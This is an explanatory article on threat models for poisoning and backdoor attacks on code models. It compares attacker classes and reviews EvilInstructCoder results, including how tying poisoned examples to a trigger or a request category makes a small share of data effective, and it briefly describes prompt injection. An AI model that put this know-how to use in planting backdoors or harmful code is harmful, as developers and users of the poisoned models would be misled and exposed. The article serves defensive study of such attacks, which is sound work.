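# Threat models for attacks on the training of code models: from full control of data and weights to partial access to fine-tuning data

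## What is a threat model, and which parts of a code model's training can be attacked?

A code model is a language model trained to write, complete, explain or repair software. Some code models only return text. Others are part of coding agents, which connect the model to tools that let it edit files and run commands. Code models learn from examples, many written by strangers. Someone who tampers with those examples, or with the model during training, may be able to change the code it later writes. In *Security of Language Models for Code*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) found 16 papers up to August 2024 in which researchers planted hidden behaviour in code models this way.

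A threat model states what researchers assume about an attacker: what the attacker wants, knows, can do and cannot do. How worrying a demonstrated attack is depends on these assumptions. An attacker who trains and publishes a whole model has far more power than one who slips a few examples into somebody else's dataset.

### How developers build a code model

Most code models go through similar stages, with different people supplying the material along the way. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, note that different organisations often collect the data, train the model and build the product. Each organisation inherits any tampering that the previous one missed.

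Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes the collection that Alibaba's Qwen team used for one open model. The team took a general pretrained model and trained it further on trillions of tokens (word fragments), including source code from GitHub in 370 programming and related languages, pull requests (proposed changes to a project) and web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Whole code repositories alone came to about 600 billion tokens. The data at this stage comes from anyone who posts code or text publicly. Only the model's maker sees the assembled collection, which is too large for anyone to read, so the Qwen team uses software to filter out anomalous files and another language model to rewrite web pages into clean text.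 These steps are meant to improve quality, so they may not remove a planted example that is well written.

An outsider still has only limited control over pretraining. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), which studies language models in general, assumes an attacker who has no access to the training data, software or weights and cannot control which web pages the developer collects.

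The next stage is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. This is often instruction data, which pairs requests with desired responses. For coding agents, it may also consist of recorded sessions, which log the prompts, commands and edits in a piece of work for the model to imitate. Developers differ in how much they rely on outsiders for this data. The Qwen team used in-house data, agent sessions it had validated by running them, and answers to coding questions it had filtered for correctness and security. The American company Arcee blended public instruction data with its own and took much of the coding data from recorded agent sessions, according to its *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026).

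The public supply of such sessions is growing. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) gathered almost 18,000 from open-source developers who had agreed to logging. Hugging Face, a large public host of models and datasets, began accepting raw session logs in April 2026, and its *Agent Traces on the Hub* (2026) lists building training data among the uses. Trace Commons, a volunteer project described in *An open commons for code agent traces*, collects donated sessions into one open dataset. The checks around these uploads mostly protect the donor. Hugging Face's page advises uploaders to look for secrets and personal data before they publish, and Trace Commons strips usernames and file paths on the contributor's own machine. Neither precaution would stop a contributor who wanted to mislead the model. Whoever trains on the data has to check for that, and a fine-tuning set is at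 least small enough for a team to sample by hand.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes tasks drawn from real GitHub issues, with a reward that depends on automated tests. *CodeMidas* (2026), by researchers at Xiaomi and three universities, turns 3,185 open-source codebases into 5,545 such tasks. Strangers therefore again supply the raw material, while the developer's own software sets the tasks and scores the attempts. The developer can check a task by running it, as the Qwen team did after its task-building agents had taken shortcuts. The team discarded scoring programs that did not work.

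The developer may then release the model as a checkpoint, a saved set of weights that others can download, run or train further. Anyone who downloads it can test how it behaves, but a model such as Qwen3-Coder-Next consists of 80 billion numbers, which nobody can inspect line by line as they would a program.

Other companies build on such releases. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, started its Composer 2 model from Kimi K2.5, a checkpoint of about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor added more pretraining on code, a short fine-tuning phase and a long run of reinforcement learning. Nothing about this case suggests sabotage, but it shows that a company can choose all the later training data and still depend on someone else for the starting weights. Cursor selected those weights by measuring coding knowledge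 and similar skills, and a model with a hidden fault could score well on such measures.

### The four parts of a threat model

An invented and harmless case helps to fix the terms. Brindle, a small firm that makes invoicing software, downloads an open code model and fine-tunes it on a public dataset of 5,000 instruction examples. A stranger has contributed 50 of them. The stranger would like the model to slip a comment praising a certain brand of tea into the code it writes. (Comments are notes for human readers, which the computer ignores.)

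The attacker wants the model to write the tea comment and otherwise behave normally, because users would soon abandon a model that wrote bad code.

The stranger can read the rest of the dataset, because it is public, and can guess which checkpoints people are likely to train on it. The stranger has never heard of Brindle and does not know its training settings.

The stranger's capabilities amount to writing 50 examples, both the requests and the responses.

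The limits are that the stranger cannot edit the other 4,950 examples, the starting weights or the training software, cannot enter prompts into the finished model at Brindle's offices, and cannot stop Brindle from discarding the 50 examples.

Published threat models follow much the same pattern but differ most in the limits they place on the attacker. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who inserts a few instruction examples, about 1% of the total. This attacker cannot change the base model's weights, the training algorithm or the order of the data, and cannot see the standing instructions that the model receives in use. In *Kerkoporta* (2026), a study of coding agents, the attacker chooses the training data and the fine-tuning method, then publishes the resulting checkpoint. That attacker also knows how common agent software presents information to a model,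 which anyone can learn by running the software. After publication, the attacker cannot control who downloads the model or which agent software they run it in.

Brindle is exposed to both kinds of attacker. The stranger whose 50 examples are in the dataset resembles the attacker in *PoisonForge*, and whoever published the starting checkpoint is in the same position as the attacker in *Kerkoporta*. Brindle would learn very little about the stranger's examples from a 90% success rate in an experiment on checkpoints.

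### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Data poisoning means placing harmful examples in training data to change what a model learns. Vassilev and colleagues use a separate term, model poisoning, for attacks by someone who controls the model and its parameters. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) complain that some researchers use "poisoning" for both, although the techniques and implications differ considerably.

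A backdoor is harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Chen and colleagues explain that in code, the trigger might be a variable name or a word in a comment. If Brindle's model praises tea only when a request contains a particular made-up word, it has a backdoor and that word is the trigger. If it instead praises tea whenever someone asks for a function that formats dates, the stranger has poisoned the model without a trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) covers a harmful version of this second case, in which a model writes insecure code in response to ordinary requests. Some authors define poisoning more narrowly, such as Chen and colleagues, whose glossary defines a poisoned sample as one that contains a trigger.

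A trigger hides the behaviour from routine testing, because the testers do not know what to type. But the trigger has to reach the model, so Vassilev and colleagues class backdoors as attacks that need control over later inputs as well as training data. Brindle's stranger does not control later inputs and would have to hope that the made-up word appeared in one by chance. Without a trigger, the stranger only has to wait, but the first engineer who tests a date function might notice the tea.

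All of these are training-time attacks. They alter the weights, and every copy of the model carries the change until later training removes it. Other attacks target the finished model and leave its weights unchanged. The best known is prompt injection, in which text from an untrusted source overrides or adds to the instructions the model is meant to follow. It works because a language model receives its instructions and the other text it reads through the same channel. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in a web page or file for the model to read during someone else's task. The planted text affects only the copies of the model that read it.

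A file in a public code repository can be used for either data poisoning or prompt injection. It is data poisoning if a developer collects the file for training and it contains a harmful example. It is prompt injection if a coding agent opens the file while working on the project and it contains hidden instructions. The two attacks need different defences, because inspecting the training data does not protect a coding agent from files uploaded later.

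### Three basic rates

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that are poisoned. With m poisoned examples and n clean ones,

p = m / (m + n).

Brindle's dataset has m = 50 and n = 4,950, so p is 50/5,000, or 1%. Sun and colleagues added 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones, which gives 10/1,010, or just under 1%. Studies do not all use the same denominator. Measured in tokens, one typical version of Sun and colleagues' dataset was 1.8% poisoned, because the poisoned examples were longer than average.

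The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of test cases in which the model does what the attacker wanted. For a backdoor, the test cases contain the trigger. Suppose that Brindle's engineers discover the made-up word, put it into 200 requests, and find tea in 150 of the answers. The ASR is 75%. (Some studies allow the model several attempts per case, which makes for a higher figure.)

The false-trigger rate is the share of ordinary inputs, without the trigger, on which the behaviour still appears. If a model praises tea in response to 4 of 1,000 ordinary requests, the rate is 0.4%. An ASR alone can mislead, since a model that praised tea in every answer would score 100% on both measures, but this would be an obvious fault rather than a backdoor.

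An attack without a trigger needs a slightly different second measure. Sun and colleagues trained general language models to insert a chosen word or name when writing poems and stories, then counted how often it leaked into unrelated tasks. Across 12 models writing poems, the average ASR was 38.8% and the average leakage was 0.47%. With the attack settings that worked best on each model, ASR exceeded 70% on 11 of the 12.

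Measuring an attack's effect also requires knowing what the model would have done without it. No clean model praises Brindle's tea, so every instance counts as the stranger's work. Insecure code is harder to attribute because models also write it without being poisoned. Baumann and colleagues collected sessions of everyday use, and code from those in which the agent wrote nearly everything introduced about 3.8 times as many security flaws per line as code that people wrote themselves. An ASR for insecure code therefore means little unless the clean model's rate is reported with it.

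### Why code raises the stakes

Code from a poisoned model can take effect without anyone reading it, unlike a poisoned chatbot's reply to a user. Chen and colleagues also point out that the meaning of code is so exact that a small change can make a program fail or do something unexpected.

Review is supposed to catch such changes. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had written for GitHub projects and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Of those with a review, 59% were reviewed only by AI tools. The lack of review may be less serious than these figures suggest, because a developer may read an agent's code before submitting it without leaving a record. Human-written code also often went unreviewed. In projects with pull requests from both, 29% of the agents' and 35% of the humans' had no review. Among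 projects that received agents' pull requests, the share that merged all of them unreviewed fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% by February 2026, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026).

Coding agents shorten the path further, because their commands take effect before there is a pull request to review. More than 45% of the tool calls that Baumann and colleagues recorded were shell commands, which are instructions to the operating system, though most were for routine work with files and version control. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote virtually all the code the developer kept. The developers were early adopters who agreed to share their logs, so others may delegate less.

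Many agents ask permission before they run a command, which should give a person the chance to stop a harmful one. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off. Anthropic also ran a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, who were shown a request to run a plainly dangerous command partway through. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it, and the rate dropped to about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than an engineer at Brindle would. Anthropic also published the result to justify handing the decision to an automated classifier. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, but about one in nine still got through.

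## How are attackers classified by what they know and control?

Most surveys classify attackers by how much of a model's training they control, and some also consider what the attacker knows about the victim. Several mix control and knowledge, so one label can cover quite different attackers.

### Two classifications made for code models

Chen and colleagues split backdoor attacks on code models into data poisoning, where the attacker controls only the training data, and model poisoning, where the attacker also controls the training process and can release the finished model on an open platform. They consider model poisoning the greater threat because of these added abilities. Of the 68 papers in their review, 16 study backdoor attacks. Thirteen of these cover data poisoning and four cover model poisoning, with one covering both.

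The distinction between data poisoning and model poisoning is not clear-cut. Chen and colleagues introduce it as a difference in the attacker's "knowledge of the target neural model" but define it by what the attacker controls. One of the four model-poisoning papers involves no attacker during training. Its researchers searched ordinary models for weaknesses that act like backdoors, which they attributed to defects in the data or the training process. Fendley and colleagues make the same distinction for language models in general, and note that a model poisoner may also alter the data.

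Yang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data*, reviewed 79 papers and gave knowledge and control separate columns. For attacks that make a model produce the attacker's chosen output, their table comes down to this:

| Attack | Knows the victim's task | Knows the victim's model | Controls data | Controls training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | No | No | Yes | No |
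| Prompt-instruction poisoning | No | No | Yes | No |
| Model poisoning during fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model poisoning during pretraining | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

(Prompt-instruction poisoning targets the instruction material that outside developers supply for large models.)

The four yes-or-no columns allow 16 combinations, but only three appear. Every attacker who controls the training also knows the victim's model, and every attacker who controls only data knows neither the model nor the task. Real attackers may not fit any of these combinations. For example, no row describes the stranger who contributed 50 examples to the dataset used by Brindle, the invented invoicing firm, because the stranger controls only data but can still make a good guess at the checkpoint.

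The last column also records a "yes" for control of training in two different cases. An attacker who poisons a model during fine-tuning trains it for the victim's intended task. If the poisoning happens during pretraining, the attacker has to hand the model over to someone else, whose further training may undo the attacker's work.

Yang and colleagues set a limit only for attackers who poison data. They argue that, in practice, the poisoned share should stay below 5% of the victim's training set because outsiders have limited reach and need to avoid notice. They call some published data-poisoning experiments impractical for exceeding this limit, including one that poisoned between 5% and 20% of the data. For Brindle, 5% would be 250 of the 5,000 examples.

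A percentage may be the wrong unit for such a limit. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats from generative AI, reports that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in general language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and that the number of documents mattered more than their share of the training data. In a pretraining collection, 250 documents are a tiny fraction of 1%, so an attacker who stays within the 5% limit could have far more poisoned material than they need.

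### A matrix of four attackers

Comparing attackers requires dividing control more finely than into "data" and "training", so the matrix below has five columns. It leaves out knowledge for now. "Weights at release" means the checkpoint as published, "later training" means any training the victim then does on that checkpoint, and "input at use" means the text the finished model receives.

| Attacker | Training data | Training procedure | Weights at release | Later training by the victim | Input at use |
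|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-control attacker | All | All | Yes | The attacker runs any that takes place | Depends on deployment |
| Model supplier | All, until release | All, until release | Yes | No control | Depends on deployment |
| Data contributor | Part of the fine-tuning data | No control | No control | Only through the planted examples | Depends on deployment |
| Indirect attacker | Public material that a developer may collect | No control | No control | Only if the material reaches the victim's data | Depends on deployment |

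A dishonest company that built a model and rented it to Brindle as a finished service would be a full-control attacker. If the same company published the weights for Brindle to fine-tune, it would be a model supplier. The attacker in *Kerkoporta* is a model supplier who gives up control at release, so the attack has to lie dormant in ordinary use and work across different agent software.

Brindle's stranger and the attacker Sun and colleagues describe are both data contributors. An indirect attacker is one step further removed from the training data. In *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025), the attacker publishes code in repositories and on developer forums and may try to make it look popular, but a developer still has to collect it.

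Training procedure and weights need separate columns because an attacker can have access to one without the other. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026), which concerns the theft of private training data from language models, includes an attacker who interferes with training but afterwards has no access to the parameters and can only query the model. Someone who tampers with an open-source training library could be in a similar position. The matrix covers the most common cases, and none of its four rows describes this kind of attacker.

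The last column has the same entry in every row because access to the model's input depends little on access to its training. Only an attack with a trigger needs the input to contain something specific, and the attacker in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, who controls a small share of the data, can choose an attack with or without one. Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* that even an attacker who controls only a few examples could deliver a trigger through a pull request or a publicly available interface. The stranger can submit a pull request to Brindle's model if Brindle sets it to review those from the public, but has no such access if the model only reads code written in the office.

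EvilInstructCoder, with two attack scenarios, and *Malice in Agentland*, with three threat models, each cover more than one kind of attacker.

### Which attackers can be ranked?

If attacker A can do everything that attacker B can, and more besides, A can always copy B's best attack. A's best result therefore cannot be worse than B's. Write S(A) and S(B) for the sets of attacks open to each, and V(x) for how well attack x works on a given victim. If S(A) contains all of S(B), then

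max V(x) over S(A) ≥ max V(x) over S(B).

Suppose the stranger's 50 examples make Brindle's model praise tea in 30% of its answers. An attacker with full control of the training could add the same 50 examples, change nothing else and expect the same 30%, and might then find a more effective attack.

Researchers have ranked attackers on machine learning by what they know and control for at least a decade. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) gives the example of a network intrusion detection system, where an insider who can read the model is strictly stronger than an eavesdropper who sees only the traffic. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) lists nine capabilities that an attacker might have over a dataset or model and charts which ones imply others. For example, someone who can change a whole dataset can also change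 part of it or add to it. The paper argues that an attacker with a stronger capability than an attack requires can still carry it out, but will probably have to adapt the technique to a different point of entry.

The inequality applies to the best attack available, whereas an experiment reports the best attack its researchers tried. If one team reports 60% success with full control and another reports 80% with a few planted examples, those results don't contradict the inequality. The teams may have attacked different models or counted success differently, or the first team may have missed a better attack.

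A similar argument works for defences, but only if they come with a guarantee. *Trust a Few* (Mittal and Thakkar, 2026) studies cryptographic protocols, where software can check whether a protocol meets a security goal under stated assumptions. Adding an assumption, such as that a certain key stays secret, only takes options away from the attacker, so a goal that holds against a stronger attacker also holds against a weaker one. Machine learning mostly lacks such guarantees. Vassilev and colleagues, writing for the US standards institute NIST (2025), note that the widely used algorithms have no comparable security proofs, so the evidence for most defences comes from tests.

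A defence that passed a test against a strong attacker may still fail against a weak one. Lee and colleagues observe that many defences look for statistical anomalies that become easier to detect as the share of poisoned data rises. Such a defence could catch a full-control attacker who poisoned half the data but miss 50 poisoned examples in 5,000. A full-control attacker could also poison that small a share, but a test with half the data poisoned would not show whether the defence works in that case.

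Some attackers cannot be ranked against each other, and the most important such pair is the model supplier and the data contributor. Suppose the supplier of Brindle's checkpoint had also built a bias toward tea into it. The supplier could change every weight, but Brindle's later fine-tuning might weaken the bias, and the supplier has no control over that. The stranger who contributed the 50 examples cannot change the starting weights, but those examples are part of the fine-tuning itself. Neither attacker can carry out the other's attack, so the success rate of one is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the success rate of the other.

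An attacker who published both the checkpoint and the examples would rank above one who published only one of them. The data contributor usually ranks above the indirect attacker, because a contributor can put the same text directly into the dataset without waiting for a developer to find it. But an indirect attacker's public web page might end up in the pretraining data of Brindle's checkpoint, which a contributor to a fine-tuning dataset cannot reach.

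This arrangement is a partial order, meaning that some pairs are ranked and others are not. In *SoK*, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) built partial orders for what attackers know about image classifiers. They did not rank having the victim's training data against having fresh data from the same source, because neither includes the other. They also found that attackers who lacked information about the model could do almost as well by using information about its training. It therefore takes an experiment to find out whether two unranked attackers are about equally dangerous.

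### What does the attacker know?

Security researchers usually describe an attacker's knowledge with three labels. As Vassilev and colleagues define them, a white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data, the model's architecture (its internal design) and the training settings. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system, but may be able to send the model queries. A grey-box attacker is anywhere in between, and might know the architecture but not the weights. Few real attackers know as much as a white-box attacker, but researchers study this case because it tests a system against the worst opponent it could face.

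Knowledge helps a poisoner plan an attack. According to *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), white-box attackers can use the model's parameters and gradients (measures of how its errors change as its weights change) to design poisoned examples. Black-box attackers can work with a substitute model and hope that the results carry over to the target model.

Knowledge is what an attacker can read, and control is what they can change. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) makes this distinction and adds that researchers often treat each as simply present or absent. Anyone who downloads the open checkpoint that Brindle started from can read all of its weights but cannot alter Brindle's copy. Conversely, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues use "contribute" for the ability to add to a dataset without being able to read it, and say that this is enough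 for some poisoning and backdoor attacks.

An older scheme, called FAIL, separates what attackers know from what they control. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Technical Report*. Three of its four dimensions cover the attacker's knowledge of the features the model uses, the learning algorithm, and the training examples (instances). The fourth, leverage, covers which features the attacker can modify. Suciu and colleagues objected that "black-box" meant different things in different papers. One black-box attacker knew every feature the model used, and another had only the raw data. They gave a commercial malware detector as an example of a system that fits neither extreme, since its architecture is publicly known, its training data is private, and only some of its features are secret.

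An attacker with little control can still know a great deal. Fendley and colleagues note that many data-poisoning papers assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure and can therefore test the attack in advance. Brindle's stranger could only test it by guessing the procedure.

Lee and colleagues gave the attacker control of only a small share of the training data. The attacker planned the attack with one model, and the researchers then tested the poisoned data on victim models with a different architecture. The mismatch lowered the attack's success rate by at most 3.0 percentage points on three tasks: finding flaws in code, recognising equivalent pieces of code and repairing bugs. Keeping the architecture secret would therefore have protected the victim very little, at least against this attack. The result is weaker evidence about an attacker who guesses wrong about the rest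 of the training data or the training settings.

Even recent papers use the knowledge labels to describe what an attacker controls. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) use "white-box" for a malicious model builder with full control of the training and "black-box" for someone who can only poison data. By contrast, *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) classes most backdoor attacks as white-box because they need access to training or fine-tuning data. Yet its table lists several data-poisoning attacks as grey-box. The table also gives different labels to two attacks on code-completion models, CodeBreaker (white-box) and TrojanPuzzle (grey-box), although both poison a model of the same family during fine-tuning.

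Das and colleagues would therefore classify Brindle's stranger as a black-box attacker, while Zhou and colleagues would classify the stranger as either white-box or grey-box. Anyone comparing two papers has to check what each attacker can read and change.

### How much access is realistic?

Zhou and colleagues criticize most attacks on fine-tuning for assuming full access to the victim's tuning dataset. They argue that restricting this access would make the attacks more practical, and suggest that future work assume grey-box access to a smaller subset of the data. As an example of an attack that requires too much, they cite one on training from human feedback that needed to poison at least 5% of the samples.

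The suggestion suits datasets with many contributors, where one outsider would struggle to supply a large share. As Lee and colleagues note, someone also has to write each extra example and place it in a public source, the example then has to survive the developer's collection process, and every addition increases the attacker's risk of exposure. This argument rests on plausibility and would be stronger with measurements of how much of a real fine-tuning dataset a single contributor typically provides.

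The assumption that an attacker can poison only a small subset of the training data also makes sense only for attackers who work through data. Das and colleagues argue that the opposite assumption, full control of training, is increasingly realistic too. Platforms such as Hugging Face let third parties publish models, and users can see little of where those models came from. A malicious publisher can poison any amount of the training data, even all of it, but is limited by the need to offer a model good enough for people to want. Das and colleagues assume that the publisher fine-tunes an existing model, which is much less work than training one from scratch.

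Both assumptions are realistic for a firm like Brindle. A 5% limit is a reasonable starting point for judging the dataset, but it does not apply to the publisher of the checkpoint.

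## What did studies find that compared several attackers side by side?

Two papers each test several attackers in one set of experiments, so the results for different attackers are easier to compare than results from separate papers. One covers code models, and the other covers agents that use tools and browse the web.

### Full and partial control in EvilInstructCoder

*Assessing Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities in Code Large Language Models* (Hossen, Zhang and colleagues, April 2024) introduced EvilInstructCoder, a framework for testing attacks on the instruction tuning of code models. As far as Hossen, Zhang and colleagues knew, nobody had studied this kind of attack systematically before. They described two attackers, one with full control of the instruction tuning and one with partial control.

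In Scenario A, the attacker has full control: they control the whole fine-tuning dataset and the model's weights, train the model and then host it for others, for example behind a website or a code editor extension. The attacker wants harmful code in every answer, so the training examples pair ordinary requests with responses that contain harmful code, which is clean-prompt poisoning. Hossen and colleagues add that the attacker might instead upload the model to a public platform, which would make the attacker a model supplier. Nobody in their experiments trains the model any further, so the results describe a model that victims use as the attacker delivers it.

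In Scenario B, the attacker is a third-party curator who alters a small part of a dataset that someone else downloads and trains on. The attacker has no influence on the training and knows little about the victim's model. The attacker wants the model to produce harmful code only when a request contains a trigger. Brindle's stranger would fit Scenario B if the praise for tea appeared only when a request contained a made-up word.

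The team attacked three open models of about 7 billion parameters: CodeLlama 7B, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and StarCoder2 7B. They started with a public instruction dataset of more than 121,000 examples and kept the 16,393 that contained valid Python code. They trained the models with QLoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of additional ones. Each model then answered each of the 164 Python problems in HumanEval, a standard benchmark, 100 times, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each answer contained harmful code. The main measure, ASR@1, is the chance that a single answer contains harmful code. ASR@10 is the chance that at least one answer in ten does.

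| Model | Clean model | Scenario A, all examples poisoned | Scenario B, 81 examples poisoned, trigger present | Scenario B, trigger absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 1.0% | 98.2% | 86.3% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 0.5% | 96.6% | 81.7% | 0.7% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 1.2% | 97.3% | 76.9% | 0.5% |

The 81 examples in Scenario B are 0.5% of the dataset. At a rate of 3%, ASR@1 rose above 96% on all three models. ASR@10 was already 100% at the lowest rate, so it could not show any difference between the models or between the two scenarios.

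The models' coding ability barely changed. The share of HumanEval problems they solved at the first attempt changed by −2.8 to +1.2 percentage points in Scenario A and fell by 1.0 to 3.8 points in Scenario B. According to a later version of the paper, the team disabled the harmful part of each answer before running the benchmark's tests. Because the scores cover only the rest of the program, they support the claim that a user would still get working code, but not that the whole answer would behave normally when run.

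### The two attackers want different things

The attacker in Scenario A needed far more poisoned data. With about 1,640 examples poisoned (10%), ASR@1 stayed low on every model, and the highest ASR@10 was 34.8%. With half of the examples poisoned, ASR@1 reached 31.1% on DeepSeek-Coder, 42.4% on StarCoder2 and just over 48% on CodeLlama. The contributor in Scenario B achieved higher success rates than these with 81 examples.

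The results differ because one attacker wanted harmful code in response to every request, while the other wanted it only after a trigger. The extra access in Scenario A cannot explain the weaker attack, because that attacker could have planted the same 81 examples.

Some arithmetic shows why this matters so much. Suppose a model simply imitates its training data. What it does with a request then depends on how often similar requests had a harmful response, so the relevant figure is

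r = poisoned examples with a given feature / all examples with that feature.

In Scenario A, nothing in the request separates poisoned examples from clean ones, so r is the overall poisoning rate. A model trained on data that is 10% poisoned should therefore write harmful code no more than about a tenth of the time. In Scenario B, the feature is the trigger. Every example that contains it is poisoned, so r = 81/81 = 100%, even though those examples are only 0.5% of the dataset. Hossen and colleagues similarly suspect that models have trouble learning the harmful code when no pattern in the data accompanies it.

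The measured rates roughly fit this account. Poisoning half the data gave 31 to 48%, and poisoning all of it gave 97 to 98%. The lower figures fall somewhat short of r, perhaps because the team sampled answers with a setting that favours a model's most likely outputs, which makes a minority behaviour rarer.

The same calculation applies to Brindle's stranger. If the 50 tea examples answer a random mix of requests, r is 1%, and the finished model would seldom mention tea. With the same access, the stranger could instead make all 50 answer requests for functions that format dates. If the dataset has 50 other examples of that kind, r is then 50% for date functions and zero for everything else.

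The experiments also test little of the full control that Scenario A grants the attacker. Both scenarios used the same base models and the same kind of fine-tuning, and the full-control attacker only poisoned more of the data. Someone who ran the training could also have changed how it worked. The Scenario A results are therefore closer to the effect of a data contributor who supplies 10%, 50% or 100% of the examples.

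The study didn't vary the attacker's goal and access separately. It included neither an attacker with full control who uses a trigger nor a contributor of 81 examples who wants harm on every request. The gap of 12 to 20 points between the two scenarios in the table therefore can't be attributed to access.

Hossen and colleagues' estimated upper bound on what any attacker could achieve is not a valid bound, because the attacks in their paper exceed it. They obtained it by telling clean fine-tuned models outright to include harmful code in their answers. CodeLlama complied 77.4% of the time, DeepSeek-Coder 81.2% and StarCoder2 56.9%. All three backdoored models exceeded these rates, StarCoder2 by 20 points, and so did all three models in Scenario A. The compliance rate measures how readily a model follows one particular harmful instruction, which depends on its ability to follow instructions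 and its willingness to obey that one. GPT-3.5, given the same instruction, complied 98.3% of the time. The baseline is still informative about the finished models, since anyone who can prompt them may not need a backdoor.

### One title page, two different results

The paper's current abstract seems to contradict these results. It reports that clean-prompt poisoning reached an ASR@1 of 75 to 86% with 1% of the data poisoned, or 162 examples. In the April 2024 version, the attack with that name did poorly even with 10% of the data poisoned.

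Each figure is correct for the version of the paper it comes from. In March 2025 the team rewrote the paper, retitled it *Double Backdoored* (Hossen, Chilukoti and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) and renamed the framework MalInstructCoder. The revision no longer tests Scenario A as a threat model and only briefly mentions attackers who host their own model. Both of its attackers can alter only a small part of the fine-tuning data.

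The revision also changes what "clean-prompt poisoning" means. The attacker now wants harmful code only in answers to requests about managing an operating system, rather than in every answer. These requests still contain no special word, but their category acts as a trigger, and the revised paper describes the attack as effectively a backdoor with an implicit trigger. At a 1% poisoning rate, ASR@1 on requests in the category was 86.7% for CodeLlama, 75.5% for DeepSeek-Coder and 84.9% for StarCoder2. On ordinary HumanEval problems, it was about 1%.

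The revision includes the missing test of a contributor who has no target. The team adapted AutoPoison, an earlier attack that it considers equivalent to the untargeted version of its own, and poisoned 1% of the examples at random. ASR@1 was between 0.3% and 1.0%, no higher than for clean models. Taken together, the two versions fill in much of the picture:

| Share of data poisoned | Harm on every request | Harm on one category of request | Harm only with a trigger |
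|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 96.6–98.2% | – | – |
| 50% | 31–48% | – | – |
| 5% | – | over 94% | – |
| 3% | – | – | over 96% |
| 1% | 0.3–1.0% | 75.5–86.7% | – |
| 0.5% | – | 60–79% | 76.9–86.3% |

(All figures are ASR@1 across the same three models. A dash marks a combination without a comparable figure for all three.)

In the 1% row, only the attacker's goal changes, and ASR@1 goes from nothing measurable to more than 75%. Because the attacker controls the same number of examples each time, this is much better evidence about goals than the original comparison of Scenarios A and B.

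The row is also not perfectly controlled because the team measured the untargeted attack on HumanEval and the targeted one on 200 requests that GPT-3.5 wrote for the chosen category. GPT-3.5 also wrote the requests in the poisoned training examples. The team removed test requests that closely resembled training ones, but the two sets probably still resemble each other more than either resembles HumanEval problems, because they share a source.

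The judge may also have counted some honest answers as malicious. Its criteria for malice included executing arbitrary system commands, which an honest answer to a question about managing an operating system may well do. The revision reports how often clean models were flagged on HumanEval, but that is weak evidence about this category of request. In a separate experiment, the attack's ASR@1 was only 2.4 to 4.6% after the team had filtered most of the poisoned examples out of the data. If the team measured this on the same category, as seems likely, mistaken verdicts account for a few percentage points at most.

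An attack can fail even when the pattern in the data is consistent. For another comparison, Hossen and colleagues adapted Virtual Prompt Injection, an older attack that ties the harmful behaviour to a topic. The chosen topic was Python, and the clean examples were all in C++, Java or JavaScript, so by the arithmetic above, r should have been close to 100% for Python requests. ASR@1 on HumanEval was 70.2% for CodeLlama but only 2.1% for DeepSeek-Coder and 5.6% for StarCoder2. They attribute the better results of their own attack to more careful targeting, though the difference in test requests could also explain part of the gap. In either case, a model has to learn the pattern and apply it to new requests, which DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder2 mostly failed to do.

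The results also depend heavily on the kind of harmful code. Most of the experiments used a plain form, set apart from the rest of the answer by fixed markers. On CodeLlama 7B, the same 0.5% backdoor worked 86.3% of the time with the plain form but only 44.3% of the time with a less conspicuous one. That 42-point drop is more than three times the gap between Scenarios A and B for the same model. The team found no consistent effect of model size on the backdoor. The less conspicuous form worked more often on the 34-billion-parameter version of CodeLlama (87.1%) than on the 7B version, but less often on the larger version of StarCoder2 (38.4%) than on the smaller one (76.4%).

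The backdoor results, the results without the trigger and the supposed upper bounds are identical in the two versions, even though the original describes 100 answers per problem and the revision describes 10. The team probably carried the old results over, so the revision shouldn't count as an independent measurement of the backdoor.

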